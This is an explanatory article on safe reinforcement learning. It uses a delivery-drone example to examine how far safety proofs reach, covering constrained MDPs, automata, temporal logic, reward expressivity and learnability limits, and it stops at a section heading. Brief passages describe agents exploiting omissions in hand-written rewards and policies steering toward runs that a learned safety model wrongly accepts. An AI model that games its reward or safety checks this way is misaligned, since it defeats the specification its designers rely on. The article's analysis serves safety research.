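# Why safe reinforcement learning methods fall short of firm guarantees

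## Reinforcement learning and the parts of a safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. AlphaZero learned Go this way, and engineers now use the same method to train walking robots and drones. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn this way while meeting safety requirements. Some of its methods come with a mathematical proof, but how useful that proof is depends on what it covers.

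*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a delivery drone on a map of square cells, some of them occupied by buildings. The drone's cell is the state, and the actions are moves in the four compass directions. The drone receives a reward for reaching its destination, a penalty for crashing and a small penalty for every move. Wind from the south-west makes the outcome of an action uncertain. In one cell close to the buildings, a drone that steers north reaches the free cell ahead with probability $p$ and drifts into a building with probability $1-p$.

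Researchers write such a setting as a Markov decision process (MDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the rule, often a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

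$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

At the start, the agent does not know $P$. It has to try actions whose results it cannot foresee (exploration) before it can rely on the ones that have worked best (exploitation). Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call balancing the two a key problem of the field, since the agent has no obvious sign that it has explored enough.

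### Why a high reward is no assurance of safety

A drone trained from scratch learns to avoid buildings by flying into them. These crashes do little harm in a simulator, but they mean that ordinary training offers no assurance of safety while the drone is learning.

A different problem arises after training. Because $J$ is an average, a small gain on most flights can outweigh a crash on a few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 100 for a delivery, −100 for a crash and −1 for each move. A short route between buildings takes 10 moves and ends in a crash 2% of the time, while a detour takes 18 moves with no risk. Without discounting, the short route is worth about $98 - 2 - 10 = 86$ and the detour $100 - 18 = 82$. An agent that takes the short route and crashes on one flight in fifty has therefore learned correctly, because that policy maximizes the expected reward. The drone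 in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* behaved this way. The wind had a 5% chance of displacing it in each cell, and the agent trained without further protection settled on the shortest and narrowest path, despite its relatively high risk of hitting a building.

Raising the crash penalty can fix the invented example, where any penalty above 300 makes the detour the better choice, but a designer can calculate that threshold only by knowing the crash probability beforehand. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) tests penalties on a simulated drone trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. The drone was penalised for collisions, for entering a margin around obstacles, and for being on course to enter that margin within half a second. PPO still gave up safety for a higher return, and larger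 penalties made its training unstable. Penalties worked better on a humanoid robot's squatting task, where PPO with a well-chosen penalty weight was about as safe as the paper's own method and performed about as well. The paper argues that the right weight varies a great deal from task to task and that nobody knows how to pick it in advance.

Other failures have little to do with the size of the penalty. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a hand-written reward can omit a detail that the agent then exploits, and that even with a correct reward, a policy may act unsafely in situations unlike those it trained on. They also ran five common algorithms, with ten random seeds each, on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The versions without a safety mechanism kept violating the safety limits even after training had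 converged.

### The five parts of a guarantee

Goodall and colleagues state the field's aim as finding an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that $\pi^* \models \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the safety requirement and $\models$ means "satisfies". Most of the difficulty is in what "satisfies" means. To judge a proof, a reader needs to know five things: the property, the environment model, the strength of the claim, the period it covers and the object it certifies.

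**The property** is the requirement itself. For the drone it might be "never enter a cell with a building", an altitude corridor $z_{\min} \le z_t \le z_{\max}$, or a budget for the total time spent near buildings. The first two must hold at every step, while the third limits only a total. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A single violation breaks the glass, so good behaviour on average is not enough.

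**The environment model** is the description of the surroundings that the proof relies on, here the map and the behaviour of the wind. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, observe that every safety guarantee derives from the assumptions made in formulating the problem. Krasowski and colleagues require only that the model be conformant, meaning that it allows for everything safety-relevant that the real system can do, so it need not be exact. A model that allows gusts of up to 10 metres per second covers a day with gusts of 8 but not one with gusts of 12. The drone also relies on its sensors to relate the model to its real surroundings. A proof that the drone never enters a cell marked "building" does not protect it if the camera fails to recognise the building, so a fully autonomous system's perception software needs its own verification.

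**The strength of the claim** has three grades, which Brunke and colleagues call levels of safety. The cost at step $t$, written $c_t$, is positive when the agent breaks the requirement.

- A guarantee in expectation bounds an average over many runs: $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c_t\big] \le d$.
- A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of a violation: $\Pr(c_t \le 0) \ge p$.
- An absolute guarantee excludes violations: $c_t \le 0$ at every step of every run.

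A limit on the average still allows some flights to be much worse than others. If the drone may spend an average of five seconds per flight inside the margin around buildings, it can meet the budget by spending five seconds there on every flight, or a hundred seconds on one flight in twenty and none on the rest. Limiting the average does limit the probability of a crash in one special case. When each step inside a building costs 1 and the budget is $\delta$, the chance of a crash on a flight is at most $\delta$, because the probability that something happens at least once cannot exceed the expected number of times it happens. Mestres and colleagues prove a version of this for discounted costs. They stress that the two constraints are still not equivalent, since a policy can meet the limit on probability and fail the limit on the average.

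In a probabilistic safety claim, $p$ may refer to a single step or to a whole run. Brunke and colleagues define it for each step. If the steps were independent, a drone that was safe with probability 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps would finish the flight without a violation only about 37% of the time. The more recent work states the limit for the whole run, which is what an operator cares about.

**The period** may be training, the time after learning has converged, or deployment. Zhao and colleagues sort the literature by this criterion. One group of methods aims for a safe final policy and tolerates unsafe ones during training, while another requires every intermediate policy to be safe. Under the stricter requirement, the agent needs either substantial prior knowledge or very cautious exploration. Many probabilistic claims about deployment also need a time limit, because an event with a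 tiny but constant chance at every step becomes practically certain if the drone flies for long enough.

**The object certified** is either the policy alone or the policy together with a filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe (a shield is one kind of filter). The difference matters when somebody copies the policy network to another machine without the filter. Krasowski and colleagues note that safety generally holds only while the filter sits between the agent and the environment. For example, a drone's policy may keep proposing to fly into a building, and the drone would hit it if the filter were removed.

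Put together, a guarantee has this general form: *if the environment behaves as the model allows, then the certified object satisfies the property, over the stated period, with strength $p$.* Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, write the probabilistic version as an optimisation problem: maximise reward subject to

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_0 \models P_{\text{safe}}) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

for every starting state $s_0$, where $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the property and $\epsilon$ the tolerated risk. An absolute claim leaves no room for $\epsilon$, and a claim in expectation puts an average in place of the probability. All of them are conditional statements. When the wind exceeds anything in the model, the theorem remains true and the drone has no protection.

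Three methods published in 2026 take different approaches to guaranteeing safety. Mestres and colleagues adjust the policy in small steps that keep an estimated constraint satisfied. RECREG trains a second, cautious policy that takes over when the first policy's chosen action is too risky; in its "exact" mode, it is given all the transition probabilities. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) builds a safety filter into the policy as its final layer. The filter moves each action to the nearest one from which a backup policy can still bring the robot to safety.

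| | Mestres and colleagues | Goodall and Belardinelli, exact mode | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | A limit on an average cost or on the chance of a collision | Any safety rule that a finite automaton can monitor | The state stays in a given safe set |
| Environment model | No model of the dynamics; conditions on sample size, step size and estimation error | Exact transition probabilities | Known, deterministic equations of motion |
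| Strength | The limit holds up to a margin, with high probability over the training data | Violation probability at most $\epsilon$ | Absolute |
| Period | A fixed number of training updates | From the beginning of training | Every step with the filter layer in place |
| Object | The policy alone | The policy with its filter and backup policy | The policy with its filter layer |

In the strength entry for Mestres and colleagues, "with high probability" refers to randomness in the training data, not on a given flight. Their theorem holds with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$ over $K$ updates, so 1,000 updates with $\bar\delta = 0.0001$ leave up to a 10% chance that the bound fails during at least one update. This 10% is separate from the collision limit that the bound concerns.

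### How researchers classify the methods

The most common classification sorts methods by the strength of their safety claim. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. Methods with soft constraints include safety in the learning objective but leave the agent free to try any action. They need no explicit model, most of the field's research uses them, and they suit settings where an unsafe action does little damage. Probabilistic methods restrict the agent with a probabilistic model, often one estimated from data, and occasionally allow an unsafe action. Hard guarantees rest on a conformant model, and Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods that provide them. They also require the guarantee to hold during both training and operation, which excludes methods that verify a finished policy. Of the 620 papers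 their search returned, 47 qualified.

A bound on expected cost can be rigorously proved and still count as soft here. Brunke and colleagues place such bounds in the lowest of their three levels, where the system merely encourages safe behaviour.

A second classification sorts methods by mechanism. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists three: shaping the reward, adding a constraint and blocking actions. For the drone, shaping the reward means penalizing crashes. Adding a constraint means using a separate cost signal with a budget, which turns the MDP into a constrained MDP. Blocking means that the command "north" never reaches the rotors when a building is too close. Goodall and Belardinelli group the first two together as methods that work through the learning objective and contrast them with methods that intervene from outside. Methods of the latter kind make up a large share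 of the "provably safe" literature.

The two classifications do not correspond exactly. Blocking can provide an absolute or a probabilistic guarantee, depending on the model behind it, or no guarantee at all. Zhao and colleagues describe several filters that use a learned estimate of danger. One had zero violations after convergence on a range of benchmarks, but a formal guarantee would require the learned estimate to be perfect, which is hard to prove.

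### Three complaints

Critics of these methods make three complaints, and each concerns a different part of the guarantee.

The complaint about scale is that proofs require too much computation as the environment model grows. Krasowski and colleagues report that one classical technique, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, becomes infeasible beyond four state dimensions because the computation grows exponentially. A freely flying drone needs about twelve dimensions, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise finds that reachability methods give strong results but scale poorly with dimension. But the limit depends heavily on the technique. The best shields for discrete models can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

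The complaint about expressiveness concerns the property, because provably safe methods mostly handle two kinds of requirement: keeping a system stable, and reaching a goal while avoiding a forbidden region. Krasowski and colleagues contrast these with traffic rules, which require a car to wait at a red light and then move off safely but quickly when it turns green. A requirement such as "Do not alarm the people below" would be even harder to state in terms of the drone's cells.

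The third complaint, that the result is safer but not proved safe, concerns the strength of the claim and whether its assumptions hold. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used fewer sample runs than the theorem requires and did not keep to its limit on step size. They also replaced the direct limit on collision probability with a smoother cost, because the direct limit tended to stall learning. The resulting drone policy kept a low violation rate throughout training and avoided obstacles on real hardware. This is good evidence that the policy is safer, but the theorem does not cover it.

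Safety can still be proved in some settings. In the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, every provably safe variant avoided violations, as the theory predicts. Yun and colleagues report 100% safety on a quadrotor with ten state dimensions, and higher performance than all the methods they compared. But such proofs hold only under certain conditions. The proof by Yun and colleagues needs exact equations of motion, a small region already certified as safe, and a starting point from which the backup policy can reach that region in time. The equations are deterministic, so the theorem does not cover random gusts of wind.

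## What costs, automata and temporal logic can and cannot express

A safety proof covers only the property someone has written down, so the language used to write it matters before any learning starts. Researchers mainly use four: sets of forbidden states, summed costs, automata and temporal logic. In general, each can describe more of a run's history than the one before it and takes more computation to plan with. The order is not strict, since ordinary temporal logic cannot express a limit on an average.

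### Forbidden states and summed costs

Avoiding a set of forbidden states, such as map cells with buildings, is the easiest requirement to check, because a monitor needs only the current state and no memory of earlier ones.

A summed cost adds up a number for each state the drone visits and each action it takes, so it can limit the drone's average time close to buildings, which a set of forbidden states cannot do. For a small MDP with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy within that limit.

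A sum of costs ignores the order of events. Suppose a control tower sometimes asks a drone for its position, and the drone has to reply. In one run, the tower asks and the drone replies. In another, the drone transmits its position unprompted, and the tower's later request goes unanswered. If both runs pass through the same states equally often, their undiscounted costs are equal, even though the drone answered the request only in the first.

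### An automaton for "every request is answered within five steps"

Checking a deadline takes a small amount of memory, and a missed deadline can be detected after finitely many steps. Goodall and Belardinelli use this second feature to define a safety property as one where every run that violates it has a bad prefix, an initial sequence of steps after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise all its bad prefixes.

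The automaton needs seven states for one tower. "Idle" means that no request is waiting, states 5 to 1 give the number of steps left for a reply, and "failed" is permanent. At each step the automaton reads whether a request arrived and whether the drone replied. A reply settles every request so far, including one that arrived in the same step.

| Current state | Reply | No reply, new request | No reply, no new request |
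|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | 5 | idle |
| 5 | idle | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | idle | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | idle | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | idle | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | idle | failed | failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

A request at step 0 puts the automaton in state 5. If no reply comes, it reaches state 1 at step 4 and "failed" at step 5. A second request at step 3 changes nothing, because a reply that meets the older deadline also meets the newer one.

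This is enough to monitor the drone. To plan for it, an algorithm combines the automaton with the MDP. Each state of the resulting product MDP is a pair $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state, and its transition probabilities are

$$P^{\otimes}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s'|s,a) & \text{if } q' = \Delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the transition table above, and $L(s')$ is the label of the new state, which records whether a request or a reply has just occurred. If the map has 250 cells and the drone's state also includes two yes-or-no entries for the latest request and reply, the MDP has $250 \times 2 \times 2 = 1{,}000$ states and the product has 7,000.

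In the product, the deadline becomes a set of forbidden states consisting of all pairs with $q = \text{failed}$. The probability of keeping the deadline forever is therefore 1 minus the probability of ever reaching that set, and an algorithm given the transition probabilities can compute it in time polynomial in the size of the product. The calculation also identifies states where failure has not happened yet but is already unavoidable. For example, if the drone has radio contact only in certain cells and is three moves from the nearest one with two steps left, it will miss the deadline whatever it does.

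The number of states needed to handle several simultaneous requests depends on what counts as an answer. If one reply answers every pending request, seven states are still enough. If each reply answers only the oldest request, and at most one new request arrives per step, the automaton must record which of the five waiting places are occupied. This takes $2^5 + 1 = 33$ states. If $k$ towers each need their own reply, each tower contributes six non-failure states, and merging all failures into one state gives the automaton $6^k + 1$ states.

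| Towers | Automaton states | Product with a 1,000-state MDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 37 | 37,000 |
| 3 | 217 | 217,000 |
| 5 | 7,777 | 7,777,000 |
| 10 | 60,466,177 | about 60 billion |

The product of the MDP and the automaton grows even faster than the automaton alone, because the MDP must also record every tower's requests and replies. With $k$ towers and a deadline of $d$ steps, the automaton has $(d+1)^k + 1$ states, so three towers with a 60-step deadline need 226,982 states.

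Monitoring still takes little computation, since a program can run ten seven-state automata side by side. Planning takes more because the drone can be in only one place, and flying towards one tower's contact zone may mean missing another tower's deadline. A learning agent can avoid building the whole table in advance. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) describes how the agent can construct the product as it moves, by updating the environment state and the automaton state separately. This saves memory for pairs of states the agent never visits, but it still has to learn what to do in those it does visit.

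### Temporal logic and liveness

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about infinite runs. Its main operators are $X$ (at the next step), $G$ (always), $F$ (eventually) and $U$ (until). With $r$ for "a request arrives" and $g$ for "the drone replies", the deadline reads

$$G\big(r \rightarrow (g \vee Xg \vee XXg \vee \dots \vee XXXXXg)\big).$$

Without the deadline, the requirement is $G(r \rightarrow F g)$, which means that every request is eventually answered. This is a liveness property. No finite run can violate it, because the reply may still come however long the tower has waited. The automaton shrinks from seven states to two, "idle" and "waiting", and a run now passes if the automaton visits "idle" infinitely often. There is no "failed" state in which a monitor could raise an alarm.

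Formulas are often much shorter than the automata they describe. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard worst case, in which translating an LTL formula into a deterministic automaton takes doubly exponential time. For a formula of length $n$, this is on the order of $2^{2^n}$, which has 309 digits at $n = 10$. Finding the best policy for an LTL formula in a known MDP has a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in every case. Everyday formulas often produce far smaller automata, as the seven-state automaton shows. Once the automaton exists, finding an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the product of the MDP and the automaton.

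### Tasks that no reward function expresses

Most learning algorithms maximise a reward, but a reward cannot always replace these languages. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for rewards that depend only on the current transition (Markov rewards), in finite environments with deterministic policies. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if exactly those policies are optimal from the starting state.

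A simple counterexample from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. The acceptable policies are therefore (1,2) and (2,1). If a reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so (1,1) and (2,2) are also optimal, even though the task excludes them. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid is another task that no Markov reward can express. In random environments with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks per setting and found some inexpressible ones in nearly every setting. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

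Many of these examples can be expressed by adding memory to the state, which is what the automaton product does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the theorem concerns rewards that are Markov on the original state space. If the state also records the direction of the last move, a penalty for changing direction expresses the grid task. This requires five times as many states, because the record can be any of four directions or "not moved yet".

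However, discounted rewards fall short even with memory. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) considers the goal "eventually reach $b$" and allows the reward to depend on the entire history. It then chooses transition probabilities that make the certain route to $b$ extremely slow. Discounting removes nearly all the reward at the end of that route, so a faster route that sometimes fails scores higher. The same argument applies to safety goals. Rewards averaged over an infinite run avoid the problem for both kinds of goal, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) extends this result to all of LTL, provided that the reward has a finite memory.

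Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. This is stricter than requiring it to make one chosen policy optimal, which some reward can do for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They prefer the stricter test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the policy the designer gets depends on how the reward ranks imperfect ones. The stricter test leads to three negative results.

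The first concerns constraints. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. A budget does not. Take a limit of 10 on expected cost, prefer the cheaper of two policies that exceed it, and prefer the more rewarding of two policies that respect it:

| Policy | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
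| A | 12 | 100 |
| B | 11 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 100 |

B should beat A, and D should beat C. If the score is "reward minus $\lambda$ times cost", B beats A only when $\lambda > 100$, and D beats C only when $\lambda < 100$. No penalty weight satisfies both conditions, which is a more basic problem than not knowing which weight to pick.

For a related reason, a Markov reward generally cannot express risk aversion. A cautious designer may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this preference with a concave function of the total, but whether a gamble is worth taking then depends on the points already collected, which a Markov reward cannot take into account. Skalse and Abate show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs identically, their totals differ only by a shift and a scaling, so one total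 cannot be a curved function of the other. This result considers even runs that a particular environment may rule out, and exceptions exist in special environments.

The last class, modal tasks, depends on what the agent *could* do. For example, "always be able to return to the start" requires that a way back exist, whether or not the agent takes it. For any one known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them, but no single reward works across all environments unless the requirement is equivalent to a non-modal one. LTL cannot express such requirements either, because its formulas describe only what happens along a run. Branching-time logics can express many of them because they also describe the alternatives open at each point.

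### Why finite data cannot settle an infinite requirement

Suppose a designer has written a good LTL formula and wants the agent to learn to satisfy it in an unknown environment. The usual standard for success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples must depend only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

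*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this is possible only for finitary formulas, those that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. The proof uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state $g$ with two actions. One action leads to the goal $h$ with probability $p$ per attempt, and the other leads to a trap $q$ with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in $g$. The environments differ only in which action leads to the goal and which leads to the trap.

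Always choosing the right action reaches $h$ with certainty in the long run. But until the agent has seen at least one move out of $g$, the environments look the same and it can only guess. Being right with probability $1-\delta$ therefore takes at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$ that is 161 samples when $p = 0.01$, 1,609 when $p = 0.001$ and about 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. Since nobody has told the agent $p$, no number fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues then show how to embed the same choice in an environment for any formula that is not finitary. The result holds even if the learner may sample any state it likes, and in their experiments existing LTL algorithms did need more samples as $p$ shrank.

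Safety properties are no easier, even though their violations show in finite time. "Never reach $q$" fails in the same two environments, and in their 2021 paper Alur and colleagues independently prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties. They compare a safe environment with two neighbours, in each of which a different action carries a tiny risk. No policy is close to optimal in both neighbours, yet with high probability the agent's samples from either look like samples from the safe environment.

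The theorem depends on the agent acting forever. An action with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster per step eventually leads to disaster if repeated, but on flights of 1,000 steps it does so in at most about one flight in a thousand. The agent can fail to notice such a small risk and still do nearly as well as possible on any flight of ordinary length.

### Weaker requirements and stronger assumptions

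Given that observation, the simplest reply is to add a time limit. "Every request is answered within five steps, during a flight of 1,000 steps" is finitary, and Yang and colleagues confirm that such formulas are PAC-learnable. For a drone with a limited battery, the time limit makes almost no difference. It matters more for systems that should run indefinitely, because some formulas that differ on an infinite run are equivalent on a finite one. With a fixed last step, "$p$ holds again and again" and "$p$ eventually holds permanently" both mean that $p$ holds at the end.

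Another reply keeps the infinite run but gives later steps less weight. In discounted LTL, "always $p$" scores $1-\lambda^n$, where $n$ is the step of the first failure, and scores 1 if no failure occurs. Alur and colleagues (2023) prove that these formulas are PAC-learnable, because the distant future hardly affects the score. But this also changes what the formulas mean. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a drone that is certain to crash at step 500 scores 0.993 for "never crash". Even "always $p$, and eventually not $p$", which is impossible to satisfy in ordinary LTL, has a best policy that scores about 0.5 by keeping $p$ true for 69 steps and then making it false. Discounting may be reasonable for a preference about promptness, but a discounted formula is a poor substitute for a safety claim.

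The designer can instead keep the original formula and supply more knowledge. Perez and colleagues use the recurrence time $T$, roughly the number of steps after which a run has shown its long-term behaviour. Given $T$, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples. The difficulty is knowing $T$. They derive an upper bound from the smallest nonzero transition probability $p_{\min}$:

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}$$

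For ten states, $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 600 billion steps. The true value may be far smaller, but somebody would have to know that from another source. A bound on the expected time to reach the goal is more useful where an engineer can justify one. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) shows that, in two-player games where this time is at most $L$, stopping every run after $2(L+1)/\varepsilon$ steps changes the chance of success by at most $\varepsilon/2$. With $L = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, runs stop after 2,040 steps.

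Other methods do not guarantee success within a fixed number of samples. The 2024 translation to average rewards includes an algorithm that learns any LTL objective in the limit. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) presents an algorithm whose total shortfall against the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall tends to zero. Several older methods convert the formula into rewards with a tuning parameter and are correct once the parameter is close enough to its limit. How close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats these rewards as proxies for the formula. A guarantee about the limit is of little help to an operator who has to decide on a given day whether the drone may fly.

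Restricting attention to safety properties, then, does not make learning from scratch possible. It does let a finite automaton detect every violation of a regular safety property, and with a known model it reduces planning to avoiding a set of states. But an agent can satisfy many safety properties without making progress on its task. A drone that never takes off violates no rule about collisions, and one that never leaves radio contact can meet every reply deadline. Designers usually rely on the reward to encourage progress, and the safety proof then does not cover it.

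### Harm, side effects and learned definitions

All of this assumes that someone can write the requirement down. "Do no harm" and "avoid side effects" have no agreed formal definition, and the best-known substitutes are modal, rewarding an agent for preserving its options, for example by keeping earlier states reachable or by keeping its ability to achieve other goals. Skalse and Abate point out that side effects fit naturally into this form, so their results on modal tasks and reward functions explain part of the difficulty.

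Even a formula that perfectly captured whether options are preserved would not define harm. A drone that hovers outside a bedroom window invades someone's privacy while leaving every option open. Delivering a parcel, on the other hand, may change the world irreversibly, as intended. Proving that a drone can always return to its starting state would not show whether it causes harm in either case.

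Another approach is to learn the definition of safety from people's judgements of examples. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, assume that the designer does not know the costs, the budget or even the number of constraints. Their method, TraCeS, receives whole runs, each labelled only as safe or unsafe. It trains a neural network to give every step $t$ a factor $\hat P_t$ between 0 and 1, so that the product of the factors estimates the probability that the run is safe. If a run's factors are 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.1, and the third and fifth steps account for the reduction. This fits requirements in which later good behaviour cannot undo an earlier violation.

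The learning algorithm then maximises reward while trying to keep the average estimate at 0.9 or more. To use a standard method for constrained MDPs, Low and Kumar replace the product with a sum of logarithms. This replacement is on the safe side, because by Jensen's inequality any policy that meets the new limit also meets the old one. They then discount the sum to keep it finite:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \hat P_t\Big] \ge \log 0.9 \approx -0.105$$

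With discounting, the replacement no longer errs on the safe side. The logarithms are never positive, so shrinking the later ones toward zero makes the limit easier to meet. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and every run has a factor of 0.01 at step 400 and 1 everywhere else. The discounted sum is about −0.083, which meets the limit, even though the estimated chance of a safe run is 1%.

In experiments on several continuous control tasks, TraCeS performed close to a version of the same algorithm that knew the true constraints. This is encouraging for requirements that are hard to write but easy to judge, although the experiments did not quite test such a requirement because a script supplied the labels by applying a known rule. People judging harm would disagree and make mistakes. Low and Kumar's argument that the learned constraint approaches the true one also relies on the number of labelled runs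 growing without limit.

Now suppose somebody proves that a policy breaks the *learned* definition on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its runs. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of runs that the learned model accepts although they are truly unsafe. An unsafe run is either one that the model rejects or one that it wrongly accepts, so

$$\Pr(\text{truly unsafe}) \le \epsilon + \eta.$$

The proof covers $\epsilon$ but not $\eta$, the model's error on runs of the final policy. The model's accuracy on its training data may not predict this error well. A policy that maximises reward subject to the learned limit tends to find runs that the model accepts too easily, because unsafe shortcuts still increase reward there. TraCeS counters this by labelling new runs and retraining the model as the policy changes, which should reduce the error but does not quantify it.

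If judges label 3,000 new, independent runs of the finished policy and find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe runs is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that the judges are right and conditions stay the same. This test bounds the true rate without using the proof. A proof about the learned definition can extend to starting points and conditions that nobody has sampled, but the size of $\eta$ is unknown there.

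## Limits on expected cost

Most research on safe reinforcement learning sets a budget for the sum of costs rather than using automata or logic. The theorems behind its algorithms are about average cost. At common settings, the limit given by the best-known theorem is higher than any cost the agent could incur.

### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP adds a cost function $c$ and a budget $d$ to the ordinary MDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a policy's expected cost in the same way as its expected reward:

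$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The agent's problem is then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

If there are several requirements, each gets its own cost function and budget.

An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, but one with a limit on expected cost may not. Suppose a drone has only two routes: a short one with expected reward 100 and expected cost 40, and a detour with expected reward 80 and expected cost 10. If the limit is 25, the short route exceeds it and the detour leaves part of it unused. The best policy is to toss a coin before each flight, which gives an expected cost of 25 and an expected reward of 90.

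A limit on the average cost still allows very bad runs. If one run in four costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, the policy meets a budget of 25, because $0.25 \times 100 = 25$. When costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality shows that no policy with a mean cost of 25 can reach 100 on more than a quarter of its runs. Such a policy can still reach 1,000 on up to one run in forty.

### A price that rises while the agent overspends

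Lagrangian methods turn the budget into a price. They work with the function

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. While $\lambda$ stays fixed, maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $r - \lambda c$, so a designer can add the method to almost any learning algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian, for instance, is PPO with such a price. Training repeats three steps:

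1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and averages their cost.
2. The learning algorithm improves the policy for the reward $r - \lambda c$.
3. The program updates the price, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

The penalty weight rises when the agent exceeds its cost limit and falls when the agent stays below it, so nobody has to guess the weight in advance, which is an advantage over a fixed penalty. In one test by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The robot incurred very high costs with a fixed penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

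In the example of the drone with two routes, the short route is worth $100 - 40\lambda$ at multiplier $\lambda$ and the detour is worth $80 - 10\lambda$, so they are equal at $\lambda = 2/3$. If the multiplier starts at zero, with $\alpha = 0.01$, and the learner finds the better route in every round, the drone flies the short route for five rounds while $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 each time, to 0.75. The detour is now better, so the drone switches, and $\lambda$ falls back to 0.60, where the short route is better again. From then on the drone alternates between the two routes. A smaller $\alpha$ shrinks the swings in $\lambda$ but not the swings in cost, since the drone is always on one route or the other. Even setting $\lambda$ to exactly 2/3 would not determine which route to fly, because both routes and every mixture of them then score the same.

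### The average policy and the last one

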